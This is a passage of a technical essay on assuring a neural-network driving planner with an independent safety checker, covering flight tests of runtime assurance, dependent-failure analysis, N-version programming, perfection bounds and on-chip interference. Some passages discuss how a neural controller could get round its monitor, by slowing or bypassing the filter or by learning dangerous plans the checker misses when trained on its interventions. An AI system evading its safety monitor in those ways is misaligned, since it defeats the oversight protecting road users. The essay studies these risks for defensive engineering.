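The fallback was a level 180-degree turn. In one test the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then descend through the floor. In another, he flew straight at a geofence. The guardrails banked the aircraft until it flew alongside the boundary, and for about 25 seconds they resisted his attempts to roll back towards the boundary. The hardest tests combined a geofence, an altitude floor and a 4 g limit. One lasted ten minutes and included several attempts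 to break the limits.

The altitude and geofence limits held every time, but the measured g-load briefly went slightly over its limit. Singletary and colleagues had enforced the g-load limit only by capping the command, which would have been enough if the real actuators had behaved like the simple lag in their model.

The tests exposed other weaknesses:

- Near the altitude floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the fallback. Giving the fallback more authority would reduce this, but the team preferred to leave the pilot some control.
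- Guardrails began to act relatively far from the floor, so it restricted the pilot earlier than necessary.
- In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. The team had left airspeed out of the model, and no limit covered it. They suggest adding limits on the angle of attack and the pitch angle.

The loss of speed is the most instructive case for a checker that has to carry the full rating. The aircraft was losing speed, which can lead to a stall, without breaking any rule that Guardrails enforced. The older safety trips and the safety pilot were there to catch problems that those rules didn't cover.

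Fourteen successes without a failure are weak statistical evidence. Even if the true failure rate were one in ten, that result would happen nearly a quarter of the time, and the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 19%. That bound assumes the test points were independent and equally difficult, which they weren't. The team also chose limits that an aircraft could cross safely, with the "floor" several kilometres above the real ground. The flights show that the mathematics can work on a real fighter jet despite a crude model, but they can't support an integrity rating.

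### Have Leash, a hazard analysis for a neural wingman

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues analysed a hypothetical flight test, "Have Leash", in which a neural network flies an aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. The network learns the task by trial and error in simulation. Three protective layers surround it:

- A runtime assurance filter alters the network's commands as little as possible to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a geofence.
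- The aircraft's own safety trips switch control to the safety pilot if the aircraft exceeds its limits.
- The safety pilot can take over at any time.

They used Systems Theoretic Process Analysis. Analysts diagram every controller and signal in a system, then ask how each signal could be dangerous. A command might be missing, wrong for the situation, too early, too late, or of the wrong duration. This method reveals ways an accident could happen even when no component fails, such as when two working components give conflicting instructions.

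For example, the team realised that the crew might need to change the geofence during the flight. If the new boundary left the aircraft too close to turn away in time, no filter could keep it inside. The team therefore required a check of the aircraft's starting position before the filter receives a new boundary. This check applies the fallback condition when the filter is switched on. The team also found that the filter's limits have to fit inside those of the safety trips, because otherwise an evasive turn could set off a trip and end the test.

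Their diagram shows the same weakness that the May 2023 crash exposed in Auto GCAS. The network, the filter, the safety trips and the pilot all receive the same position reports for the two aircraft. If the lead aircraft reports a wrong position, the network may steer towards the lead while the filter calculates that there is plenty of room. The safety trips would not help, because they monitor the aircraft's own state. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues require both aircraft to check the values for plausibility and the wingman to follow a contingency plan when the errors are too large. This catches a position that jumps, but a slow drift could stay plausible. The only independent check would then be the safety pilot's view out of the window.

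The analysis limits the problem by assuming that all flights take place in daylight and clear weather, high enough that terrain is not a factor. The lead aircraft flies planned manoeuvres, and no other traffic is close apart from a photography aircraft at a safe distance. If other traffic appears, the safety pilot takes control. The team also assumes that the crews or the ground station will notice any departure from these conditions. The team left the acceptable rates of missed dangers and false alarms for the designers to set later, so the analysis produced requirements but no estimate of the remaining risk.

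### The five conditions in the air

Auto GCAS has strong *coverage* because terrain is fixed and mapped. Have Leash also achieves strong coverage, by excluding terrain and nearly all traffic, which leaves one cooperative aircraft that reports its position. The X-62A's safety trips cover only the aircraft's own behaviour, which is enough for most tests because the sky is almost empty. A stopped lorry on a motorway is harder to cover because it isn't on a map and doesn't report its position.

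*Independence* is easier to achieve when the doer is a human. The g-forces that knock out a pilot don't affect a terrain database, so Auto GCAS still works when the pilot is unconscious. The May 2023 crash showed that this independence is limited, because the pilot and the system depended on the same electrical supply. Replacing the pilot with a neural network would make the doer and checker less independent, because the network would probably navigate with the same GPS and inertial data as the checker.

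*Freedom from interference* has a different meaning when the doer is a trusted human. F-16 pilots may switch Auto GCAS off, but a neural planner should not be allowed to. In the Have Leash design, the network's commands can reach the aircraft's controls only through the filter, and a separate selector can disconnect both the network and the filter. This keeps the network from bypassing the filter directly, but the network could still slow the filter down, depending on the computers they run on.

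The fallback works for Auto GCAS because there is nearly always free air above the aircraft, and the system stays inactive where the manoeuvre would be unsafe. The X-62A's fallback is a safety pilot, and the network could disable it by turning so hard that the pilot loses consciousness. The safety trips' limits on g-load help to prevent this. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues also list distraction, overload and disorientation as ways a pilot can become less capable. The uncrewed wingman that their test imitates would have no pilot on board, so its last layer of protection would have to be another machine.

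*Tolerable interventions* are easiest to achieve with Auto GCAS. It acts within a window of a fraction of a second that healthy pilots avoid entering, so it can intervene late enough to be unobtrusive and still early enough to work. On the X-62A, an unnecessary trip only spoils a test point. Motorway traffic has no comparable gap between normal and dangerous behaviour, because attentive drivers often follow more closely than the 42 metres that the RSS formula requires at 30 m/s.

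## Independence and dependent failures

When an F-16 lost electrical power over South Korea in May 2023, one fault disabled both the pilot's instruments and the system that should have rescued him. In the motorway car, one fault could likewise disable both the planner and its checker. The checker is useful only if it still works when the planner goes wrong, so the planner's QM rating depends on evidence that the two don't fail together.

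ISO 26262, as reprinted in Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, calls two failures dependent if the probability that both occur, together or one after the other, is not the product of their separate probabilities. A common-cause failure has one root cause that affects both elements, such as a loss of power. A cascading failure starts in one element and makes the other fail, as when a planner overwrites the checker's memory. Engineers have to rule out both kinds to a sufficient degree before they can use ASIL decomposition.

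### How engineers search for shared causes

ISO devotes a clause of Part 9 to the analysis of dependent failures and an annex to a framework for identifying them. Chonnad, Iacob and Litovtchenko, in *Dependent Failure Analysis for Safety-Critical IP and SoCs*, describe how chip designers at Synopsys carry out the analysis. Applied to the car, the steps are:

1. Engineers list the elements that must be independent. Here the planner is on one side, and the checker, the fallback and their sensors are on the other.
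2. They look for initiators, which are single root causes that could make several elements fail.
3. They trace the coupling factors, the shared features through which an initiator's effect spreads. A voltage spike is an initiator, and a supply line that feeds both computers is its coupling factor.
4. They choose countermeasures that remove the initiator, cut the path or detect the effect in time. Surge protection, separate supplies and a voltage monitor would do these three jobs for the spike.
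5. They verify the countermeasures, for example by simulating the failure, and judge the risk that remains. If it is too high, they improve the measures and repeat the evaluation.

Chonnad and colleagues recommend searching for dependent failures both top-down and bottom-up. A top-down search starts from a violated safety goal and looks for single causes that could produce it, so it can begin while the architecture is still a sketch. A bottom-up search starts from known causes, such as a clock fault, and follows their effects through the detailed design. A supplier that sells a chip for use in any car can't analyse the whole car, so it lists the outside measures it relies on as "assumptions of use" in the chip's safety manual. The carmaker then has to put those measures in place.

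Eclipse S-CORE's *DFA failure initiators*, a checklist from an open-source project for car software, groups the initiators of dependent failures into shared resources, communication between elements, shared inputs, unintended effects such as memory leaks, and development. The development group includes the use of the same programming tools, the same staff, or staff from the same "social-cultural context". This group applies only if decomposition requires software developed in different ways by different people. Because the checklist covers only software, an analysis of a whole car also has to include the power supply, the suppliers and the environment.

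A shortened analysis for the planner and the checker might look like this:

| Shared item | Single cause | Path to both elements | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | The voltage drops and both computers restart | One supply line | Separate supplies, and brakes that the fallback can apply on its own supply |
| Processor | A clock fault slows all calculations | One chip | Separate chips, or strict partitioning |
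| Inputs | A bump misaligns the radar, which then overstates the gap | Both elements read the same radar | A second measurement from a different kind of sensor |
| Requirements | The specification states that the brakes always achieve 6 m/s² | The planner's training score and the checker's rule both use this figure | A separate derivation and measurements of road grip |
| Tools | A compiler translates a calculation wrongly | One compiler builds both programs | Different compilers, and tests on the compiled programs |
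| Supplier | One team measures the gap from the radar instead of the bumper | The team writes both programs | Different teams, and an independent review |
| Environment | Spray from lorries hides a stopped vehicle | Both elements depend on sensors that look through the spray | Sensors with different physics, and a lower speed in spray |

The failures in the power and processor rows are familiar to engineers, and they are easier to handle because a total loss is easy to notice. If the radar sends nothing, the checker can respond by braking, but if the radar reports a wrong gap that looks plausible, both elements will use it.

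An error in a shared requirement is harder to catch by testing, because both programs can implement the error and still pass every test against the specification. Using different suppliers doesn't help if the carmaker sends the same specification to both. Spray is harder still to catch, since nothing in the car has broken.

### Why dependence dominates the arithmetic

Suppose the planner produces a dangerous plan 10⁻⁴ times an hour, or once in 10,000 hours, and the checker misses one dangerous plan in 1,000. These figures are illustrative and don't come from a real car. If the failures are independent, a dangerous plan gets through

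10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ times an hour.

Now suppose that 5% of the planner's dangerous failures have a cause that also blinds the checker. The checker catches none of these and still misses one in 1,000 of the others, so the rate becomes

10⁻⁴ × (0.05 + 0.95 × 10⁻³) ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour.

That is about 50 times worse. If 100,000 such cars each drove an hour a day, a dangerous plan would get through about once every 100 days in the first case and once every two days in the second.

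Cutting the checker's misses to one in 10,000 would lower the system's dangerous failure rate by less than 2%, because the planner and checker share nearly all the remaining failures. Cutting the shared fraction from 5% to 0.5% instead would lower the rate by a factor of more than eight. To reach the ASIL D hardware target of 10⁻⁸ an hour, shared failures and ordinary misses together could make up only one in 10,000 of the planner's dangerous failures.

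The shared fraction is also harder to measure. Engineers can estimate ordinary misses by feeding the checker thousands of deliberately bad plans, but a bad plan inserted by hand doesn't come with the misaligned radar or the spray that would have caused it on the road. To show with 95% confidence that the shared fraction is below one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 real dangerous failures of the planner, none of them shared. At one failure in 10,000 hours, that takes 30 million hours of driving. A simulator produces failures much faster, but only from causes its developers built into it.

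The same problem affects voting between channels. Werling and colleagues calculate that three voting sensors would miss a pedestrian once in 90,000 encounters, but they assume that the sensors fail independently. If all three shared a tenth of the best sensor's misses, they would miss a pedestrian about once in 9,000 encounters.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Engineers once hoped to get independence by having separate teams write their own versions of the same program. In N-version programming, these versions run in parallel and the majority determines the output. Reliability estimates for this method rest on the assumption that separate teams make unrelated mistakes.

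Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine, and told them not to discuss the work. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to write a program that decided from simulated radar reflections whether an object was a threat that called for launching an interceptor. To be accepted, each program had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each program, so that a common set would not filter the same faults out of all of them.

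Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a "gold" program that had already gone through several million tests. Six programs never failed, another 17 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, and the other four were right in more than 99%. But on some inputs, eight programs failed at once. If the programs failed independently, the chance of this happening in a million tests would be less than one in a billion, even with each program failing as often as these figures allow.

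Jack Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, quotes Knight and Leveson's conclusion that, for this problem, the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level". One limit of the experiment is that the programmers were students, most with only a few months of work experience. Another is that an error in any of 241 results counted as a failure, although only the launch decision was a true output. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the criticisms misstated what they had done. Even so, one clear counterexample is enough to show that separate development doesn't guarantee independent failures.

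One explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 99% of inputs are easy and no version ever fails on them, while on the other 1% each version fails one time in ten. Each version then fails once in 1,000 inputs overall. Independence would make two versions fail together once in a million, but in fact they do so once in 10,000, because both failures come from the same hard inputs. In general, if θ is the probability that a version fails on a given input and p is its average over all inputs, then

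P(both fail) = p² + variance of θ.

The two failures are independent only if every input is equally hard. If the two channels work differently, the second term becomes the covariance between how hard each input is for one channel and how hard it is for the other. For the motorway car, the inputs that are hard for the checker should therefore differ from those that are hard for the planner. Having separate teams build the channels doesn't achieve that if both perform poorly in the same spray.

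Diversity can still help a great deal. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider it unfair to read the experiments as evidence against diversity, since they rule out multiplying the failure rates but not a benefit from diversity. Airbus has used diverse software in flight controls for many years, apparently without a critical failure in the diverse parts. An A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in 2008 came from a poor algorithm for rejecting spikes in angle-of-attack data, and the algorithm had no diverse backup. Littlewood and Rushby take the accident as a sign that sensor data processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse system.

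N-version programming is attracting interest again because large language models can produce extra versions with little effort. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have started to generate many versions from one specification. If one model writes them all, that is equivalent to using the same staff and the same tools, which are two of the dependent-failure initiators in the S-CORE checklist.

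### A checker that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way around the problem for one kind of design. Their solution arose from the difficulty of assessing the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The primary channel has about 100,000 lines of code, and the assessors required it to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler. Nobody could credibly claim that the primary channel had no faults, but that claim might be plausible for the secondary one.

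In their terms, a channel is "perfect" if it will never have a critical failure, however long it operates. Let A be the complex channel, which fails on a fraction p_A of demands, and let p_B be the probability that the simple channel B is not perfect. The argument has three steps:

1. The system fails on a demand only if both channels fail.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect. The probability of a system failure is therefore no greater than the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
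3. Whether B has a fault doesn't change from one demand to the next. If p_A and p_B are known, a failure of A on a particular demand is no evidence about whether B has a fault, so the two probabilities multiply.

The chance that the system fails on a demand is therefore at most p_A × p_B. This bound covers the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails on exactly the demands that defeat A.

If channels A and B each fail once in 1,000 demands and nobody knows how their failures overlap, the only safe claim for the pair is one failure in 1,000 demands. If B's failure rate is replaced by a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the claim becomes one in 100,000. For the motorway car, a planner that fails 10⁻⁴ times an hour and a checker with a 0.1% chance of being imperfect give a bound of 10⁻⁷ failures an hour. This matches the first calculation above without assuming that the two fail independently.

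This argument depends on conditions that are hard to meet on the road.

Assessors need strong evidence that channel B is perfect, such as a precise specification that they trust, a proof that the program meets it, and tests without failure. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues say the bound holds only in the special cases where channel B is simple enough. They relax the claim of perfection to "quasi-perfection", a failure probability so small that it makes no practical difference.

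Perfection is judged against the critical properties the system should have, which may differ from the documented ones. A following-distance rule that developers have proved correct is still imperfect if the car in front can brake harder than the rule allows for.

The claim covers the complete design and implementation of channel B. A few lines of arithmetic that compare a gap with a limit could well be perfect, but a radar and the software that identifies vehicles among its reflections almost certainly are not. If the claim covers only the arithmetic, the rest of the channel needs a different argument.

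The basic bound applies to two channels with minimal coordination between them. The switch that chooses between the planner and the fallback is another part that can fail, and Littlewood and Rushby analyze monitored designs separately. Their analysis includes unneeded activations, which a second channel can make more frequent.

The assessors don't know p_A and p_B exactly, and their uncertainty about the two may be correlated. Suppose they are 90% sure the shared requirements are sound, in which case the planner fails 10⁻⁴ times an hour and the checker has a 1% chance of being imperfect. If the requirements are flawed, they expect the planner to fail 10⁻³ times an hour and the checker to have a 50% chance of being imperfect. Multiplying the average failure rate by the average chance of imperfection gives about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, but the correct calculation, which averages the products from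 the two cases, gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵. Shared requirements therefore weaken even this argument, although Littlewood and Rushby show that, under quite plausible assumptions, assessors need to estimate only three parameters to get a conservative bound.

The bound is also an average over two very different outcomes, because every car in the fleet has the same checker design. If there is a 0.1% chance that the design is imperfect, then most likely no car's checker ever fails critically, but if it is imperfect, every car has the same flaw. In the worst case, the checkers then stop none of the planner's dangerous plans, and the rate for the whole fleet goes back to 10⁻⁴ an hour.

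### Failures in which nothing breaks

The classical analysis looks for a fault that spreads, but in road spray the planner can drive towards a stopped lorry and the checker can allow it even when every part of the car meets its specification. ISO 21448 covers weaknesses of this kind. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes how the need for a separate standard emerged while ISO was revising ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018.

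ISO 21448 uses different terms for the same search. A functional insufficiency is a weakness in the specification or in the performance of a component, and a triggering condition is a situation that exposes it. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) points out that ISO 26262 does not adequately cover the insufficiencies of AI components. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) attributes a trained network's errors to insufficiencies that certain inputs expose, and its analysis starts by listing types of insufficiency, as engineers usually list a part's failure modes.

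Several proposals extend the search for shared causes to these weaknesses. Sari and Reuss propose ways to include the technological shortcomings of sensors and perception algorithms in the dependent-failure analysis of an automated car. For planning components, ISO 21448 recommends analysing common triggering conditions and the architecture, including its redundancies. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies both analyses to a conventional planner that optimises its trajectory with a model of the vehicle.

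For the motorway car, an extended analysis would add rows for conditions in which nothing has broken. For each condition, engineers would estimate how common it is, how often the planner fails in it and how often the checker misses. These illustrative figures show what spray could do:

| | Clear air | Heavy spray |
|---|---|---|
| Share of driving time | 95% | 5% |
| Dangerous plans per hour | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ |
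| Dangerous plans the checker misses | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |

The planner produces a dangerous plan about 10⁻⁴ times an hour on average. In tests that match the mix of conditions in normal driving time, the checker misses about 1.1 in 1,000 dangerous plans. Multiplying these averages gives an estimate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ uncaught plans an hour. The true rate is about 10⁻⁶, nine times higher, because half of the dangerous plans occur in the 5% of driving where the checker is weakest.

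Engineers can list a system's power lines and shared libraries fairly completely, but they can't do the same for the situations on a road. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* describes ISO 21448 as explicitly allowing unknown situations and providing a framework to reduce them. An extended analysis can therefore find shared weaknesses, but it can't show that it has found them all.

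### Further training can weaken the checker

The spray example also shows that a checker's miss rate depends on which dangerous plans the planner produces, so retraining the planner can change it. As the planner improves, a growing share of its remaining failures may be ones the checker can't handle.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in the driving simulator CARLA. They trained one neural network to map sensor data to driving controls and saved it at five stages of training, C1 to C5. The monitor, which did not learn, used conventional processing of lidar data to track objects ahead and triggered emergency braking when the car came too close for its speed.

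Each version of the network drove 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. The researchers first ran each scenario without the monitor, usually until the car crashed, and recorded the network's actions. They then replayed the same actions with the monitor, which could apply the brakes only in the last two seconds before the crash. In a fresh run, a false alarm might have slowed the car early and prevented the hazard from arising. The replay avoids this, but it also means the monitor could never cause a crash. Coverage is the share of the network's crashes that the monitor prevented.

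Comparing C2 with the more highly trained C5 gave the following results:

| Traffic | Crashes per km, network alone | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 vehicles, 30 pedestrians | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

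At every level, the network improved but the car with its monitor got worse. With twice the vehicles, C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 when each drove alone, but 18% more often when each had the monitor. Applying the monitor coverage measured on C2 to C5 would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre, but the actual figure was 0.174.

The fall in coverage is much too large to be chance, since the simulations produced hundreds of crashes. The increases in the last column are less certain. With at most 600 runs per version at each level, sampling error is probably around 10%, so the first increase, of 4%, could easily be noise. C2 is also the only version that did better than C5 with the monitor. The car was safer with C5 than with C1, C3 or C4 in all four kinds of traffic, so more training usually helped, but not always.

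Terrosi and colleagues don't expect their numbers to carry over to real vehicles. They trained only one network, and without the monitor their car crashed about once every one to three kilometres. They say that the experiment doesn't show whether such surprises will be common or rare, and that a safety argument still can't assume they won't happen. No replication seems to have appeared by October 2026, so how often the effect occurs with mature driving software is still unknown.

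A checker's coverage can fall without making the car more dangerous. Suppose the motorway planner produces 1,000 dangerous plans in ten million hours and the checker misses one. If retraining removes 900 of the plans that the checker would have caught, coverage falls from 99.9% to 99%, but the car is as safe as before. It becomes less safe only if the number of uncaught plans rises. This could happen if developers penalise the planner in training whenever the checker intervenes, because the planner can then improve its score either by driving safely or by producing dangerous plans that the checker misses. Terrosi and colleagues suggest testing whether training on the monitor's alerts makes the loss of coverage worse.

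They conclude that developers have to reassess the network and the monitor together after every change to the network. So if the safety case for the motorway car relies on a measured miss rate, that rate may no longer be accurate after each monthly retraining.

An argument from possible perfection is easier to reuse after the planner is retrained, because a checker without faults catches every dangerous plan, whatever mix the planner produces. The chance that the checker is imperfect stays the same as long as nobody modifies it or uses its output to train the planner, so the developers only have to re-estimate how often the new planner fails. A proof like the one behind the RSS distance also still holds after retraining if the new planner stays within the assumed acceleration limit. Neither argument covers the radar's view of the road, so for that part the developers would have to test the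 new planner and the old checker together.

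## Sharing a chip with the neural network

Even without retraining, a planner can disable a checker on the same chip by overwriting the checker's memory or slowing it down. The freedom-from-interference condition rules out such cascading failures.

Carmakers still have good reasons to share a chip. They are moving functions from many small control units onto a few central computers. Nesti and colleagues add that running the network and the safety functions on separate computers duplicates hardware, and that some vehicles lack the space or power for it.

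*Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry association ZVEI, says that without further measures, the integrity of the software on a control unit can't exceed that of its weakest element. Engineers can avoid this by developing everything on the unit to the highest ASIL involved. The motorway car's makers can't do this for the planner, so they have to show that it cannot interfere with the checker.

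### Three kinds of interference

Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, lists three kinds of interference:

- *Memory.* One program changes data that another relies on. Suppose the driver for the camera (the low-level program that operates it) writes past the end of its own buffer and changes the checker's braking parameter from 6 to 60 m/s². When both cars are doing 30 m/s, the following-distance formula then gives a minimum gap of zero, so the checker accepts tailgating.
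- *Timing and execution.* One program blocks another or takes up the resources it needs to finish on time. Suppose the neural network reads gigabytes of weights from the memory that the checker also uses. The checker still calculates the right answer, but too late for the brakes.
- *Exchange of information.* Data arrive corrupted, late, repeated or not at all. Suppose the planner hangs for half a second and its last plan stays in shared memory. The car has moved on 15 metres, so a plan to steer into a bend would now start the turn 15 metres too late. A checker that tests only the gap to the car in front would accept it as a fresh plan.

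### Protecting memory

The usual defence against overwriting is a memory protection unit, a circuit in the processor that stops a program from accessing memory outside its own area. According to ZVEI, ASIL C and D typically require one. For lower ratings, the software can detect overwrites, though not prevent them, by storing each safety variable twice, the second time with every bit inverted, and comparing the copies when it reads the variable.

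The operating system configures the memory protection unit, but software running in the processor's privileged mode can change the settings, so a faulty driver in that mode could disable the protection. The unit also checks only its own processor's accesses, so it misses those of accelerators and network controllers, which read and write memory directly. Chip designers can cover these accesses by putting the check at the memory, where requests from every source arrive. *System-Level Isolation for Mixed-Criticality RISC-V SoCs* (2026) compared several such designs and found that the choice affects how predictable memory access times are, so protecting memory from overwriting can introduce delays.

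A hypervisor goes further by dividing one computer into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. A static hypervisor assigns processor cores, memory and devices to the machines when the system starts and never changes the assignment. If the planner and its drivers have a virtual machine to themselves, even a fault in that machine's privileged mode can't reach the checker's memory. *Jiao* (2026) reports that isolation also made the timing of a robot's 1 kHz control loop much more regular. But the hypervisor doesn't interpret the messages that pass between the machines, and the machines may still share a cache and the main memory.

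### Protecting time

A cache is a small, fast memory close to the processor cores. If the planner fills it with its own data, the checker has to fetch everything from the slower main memory. Many recent Arm chips can divide their third-level cache into up to four parts. Pradhan, Ottaviano and colleagues tested this feature on three chips, including NVIDIA's Orin, in *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time* (2025). It helped protect time-critical programs, but how well depended on what the other programs were doing and how intensively. Large writes can also bypass this cache, and Orin has a further 4 MB cache that the feature doesn't divide. Software can partition a cache without hardware support by choosing memory addresses carefully, but *CVA6-RT* (2026) describes this as often impractical because it adds delay.

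Bandwidth regulation limits how much main-memory traffic a program may generate in each short period. Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues (2026), in *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems*, show why this gives only a weak guarantee. Main memory consists of banks that work in parallel. In the worst case, every request is for a different row of the same bank, and the bank needs about 60 nanoseconds between requests. Each request delivers 64 bytes, so the guaranteed bandwidth is

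64 bytes / 60 ns ≈ 1.07 GB/s.

They measured 1.04 GB/s on a Jetson Orin AGX, a development board whose peak bandwidth is 204.8 GB/s.

They then ran a test program on one core of a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer, while the other three cores wrote to a single memory bank. The test program took 88 times as long as it did alone, although the other cores wrote a combined total of less than 440 MB/s. This contradicts *Towards Mixed-Criticality Software Architectures for Centralized HPC Platforms in Software-Defined Vehicles* (2025), a literature review that states that giving programs their own cores ensures freedom from interference.

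Sullivan and colleagues wrote the interfering programs to hit one memory bank, whereas a neural network normally spreads its reads over many, so an 88-fold slowdown is not the expected result in the motorway car. The safety argument still has to cover the worst case, because the planner's software is QM and its developers don't have to show how it uses memory. A regulator that counts only total traffic would therefore have to hold the planner below about 1 GB/s, or half a percent of Orin's peak bandwidth.

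Sullivan and colleagues propose a separate traffic limit for each bank. In a simulated four-core chip, this gave about the same protection as a limit on total traffic and let ordinary programs run 5.74 times faster on average. The main industry standards for regulating bandwidth don't offer control over individual banks, though chip makers could interpret the existing limits as applying to each bank.

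With any partitioning, engineers also need a watchdog, a timer that reacts if a program doesn't report within its allotted time. For ASIL C and D, ZVEI describes a stricter version that also monitors the order of the program's steps. If a checker is seriously delayed, the watchdog can only trigger a reaction, usually braking.

### Protecting messages

To protect a message from end to end, the sender adds a checksum and a counter. If the checksum doesn't match the data, something corrupted the message on the way. If the counter hasn't advanced, the message is a repeat, so the checker can reject the planner's old plan.

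These checks don't show whether a new, intact plan is good, which is for the checker to judge. They can also miss an old plan if a separate communication program adds the counter, because that program may keep counting while it resends the same data. To avoid this, the planner should stamp each plan with the time of the sensor data behind it, and the checker should compare that time with its own clock.

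The same protection matters for sensor data that reach the checker through QM software. ZVEI also suggests that the receiver check plausibility, for instance by rejecting a speed signal that falls from 100 km/h to zero within 20 milliseconds.

### Lockstep cores and separate processors

In a lockstep pair, two cores run the same program and a circuit compares their results. This catches random hardware faults, such as a flipped bit in one core. Pradhan and colleagues note that the processor clusters used in Orin support lockstep. Lockstep doesn't help against interference, because both cores read the same overwritten parameter and wait for the same busy memory.

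A safety island is a small processor on the main chip with its own memory and usually its own clock. It shares much less with the planner, but the two still share the package and its heat, and they also share main memory if the island's data don't fit in its own memory. *CVA6-RT* also points out that dividing a chip this way costs more and can leave one part underused.

Moving the check to a separate microcontroller, as in Favaro and Piovesan's motor design, removes most of the remaining risk from sharing a chip. The RSS test would easily fit on one because it needs only the speeds of two vehicles and the gap between them. Calculating that gap from radar reflections takes more computing power. If this step stays on the main chip, the planner can still interfere with the checker.

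### The partition needs the highest rating

ZVEI requires engineers to use the highest ASIL on the control unit when they develop the mechanism that separates the software. If a hypervisor fails, the planner may gain access to the checker's memory, so the hypervisor can contribute to violating the ASIL D safety goal even though it performs no driving function. In the motorway car, this requirement applies to the hypervisor, the software that configures the memory protection unit, and any bandwidth limiter that the argument relies on.

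This work is at least familiar, because a hypervisor is a conventional program with a specification. Nesti and colleagues note that the type that runs directly on the hardware has relatively little code. But the hypervisor is still another ASIL D element that engineers have to count when they compare a shared chip with two separate ones.

### Why accelerators are harder to divide

Neural networks mostly run on accelerators, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). A processor core has only a few memory requests in progress at any time, whereas a GPU can have thousands, and the GPU's requests can crowd out the processor's.

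*Ripple* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested four typical robot tasks, including mapping nearby obstacles and estimating distances from two cameras, on NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer whose processor and GPU share one memory. The tasks ran on the processor and slowed down by a factor of 1.7 to 2.5 while the GPU ran a large language model. On a server whose GPU had its own memory, the same tasks did not slow down. Restricting the language model to 8 of the 48 compute units on the Spark's GPU helped very little.

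The DGX Spark isn't a car computer, but Orin also has a single shared memory, with less bandwidth than the Spark's. A driving network may read less data than a language model, so the factor of 2.5 is only a rough guide for the motorway car.

GPU work is also hard to interrupt at the right time. On the Spark, one step of the language model took about 70 milliseconds and processing one image took 285, while the robot tasks had deadlines of 45 to 70 milliseconds. The Spark also has no counters for memory traffic and no way to limit it. Zhang and Ma worked around this by dividing the models into layers and releasing only as much GPU work as the processor's deadlines allowed, which kept missed deadlines within their 2% target. That may be enough for their robot tasks, but a checker that runs ten times a second and misses 2% of its deadlines would be late 720 times an hour.

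Some GPUs can be divided between workloads. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (Martín, Flich and Hernández, 2026) compares NVIDIA's methods for doing this by running two networks side by side and counting how often one misses its deadline because of the other. Multi-Instance GPU, which divides both the compute units and the memory in hardware, gave the best isolation on a data-centre GPU, although larger networks still missed some deadlines. The Jetson Orin boards don't have it, but they offer Green Contexts, which reserve compute units but don't divide memory.

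On the smaller board, the Orin Nano, Green Contexts failed to isolate the networks. Together, they reached the board's power limit of about 20 watts, and the GPU's clock speed repeatedly fell to about half its maximum. On the Orin AGX, which has a higher power limit, the isolation was almost as good as on the data-centre GPU. Networks on the same chip therefore also share its power, and dividing the memory or cores between them does not prevent this.

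Jobs running on separate compute units still compete for the GPU's cache and memory. In *Understanding GPU Resource Interference One Level Deeper* (2025), a job that copied data slowed a language model by a factor of up to 1.3 on a data-centre GPU. In *Mosaic* (2026), one program slowed by a factor of 1.3 and another by a factor of 2. The interfering job's total traffic did not predict the slowdown, which is a problem for any argument that relies on a bandwidth limit.

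Another option is to let only one application use the GPU at a time. *COOK Access Control on an embedded Volta GPU* (2024) describes strategies for doing this on the Jetson AGX Xavier, Orin's predecessor. Two of them isolated the applications from each other but reduced speed somewhat. The paper didn't cover interference between the GPU and the CPU, and a simple checker would run on the CPU.

*UrgenGo* (2025) has the most realistic driving workload, with 11 chains of tasks running on a self-driving bus. Changing the priority and timing of GPU jobs cut the share of missed deadlines by 61%. Some deadlines were still missed, so an ASIL D checker can't depend on this scheduling.

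### A timing budget for the motorway car

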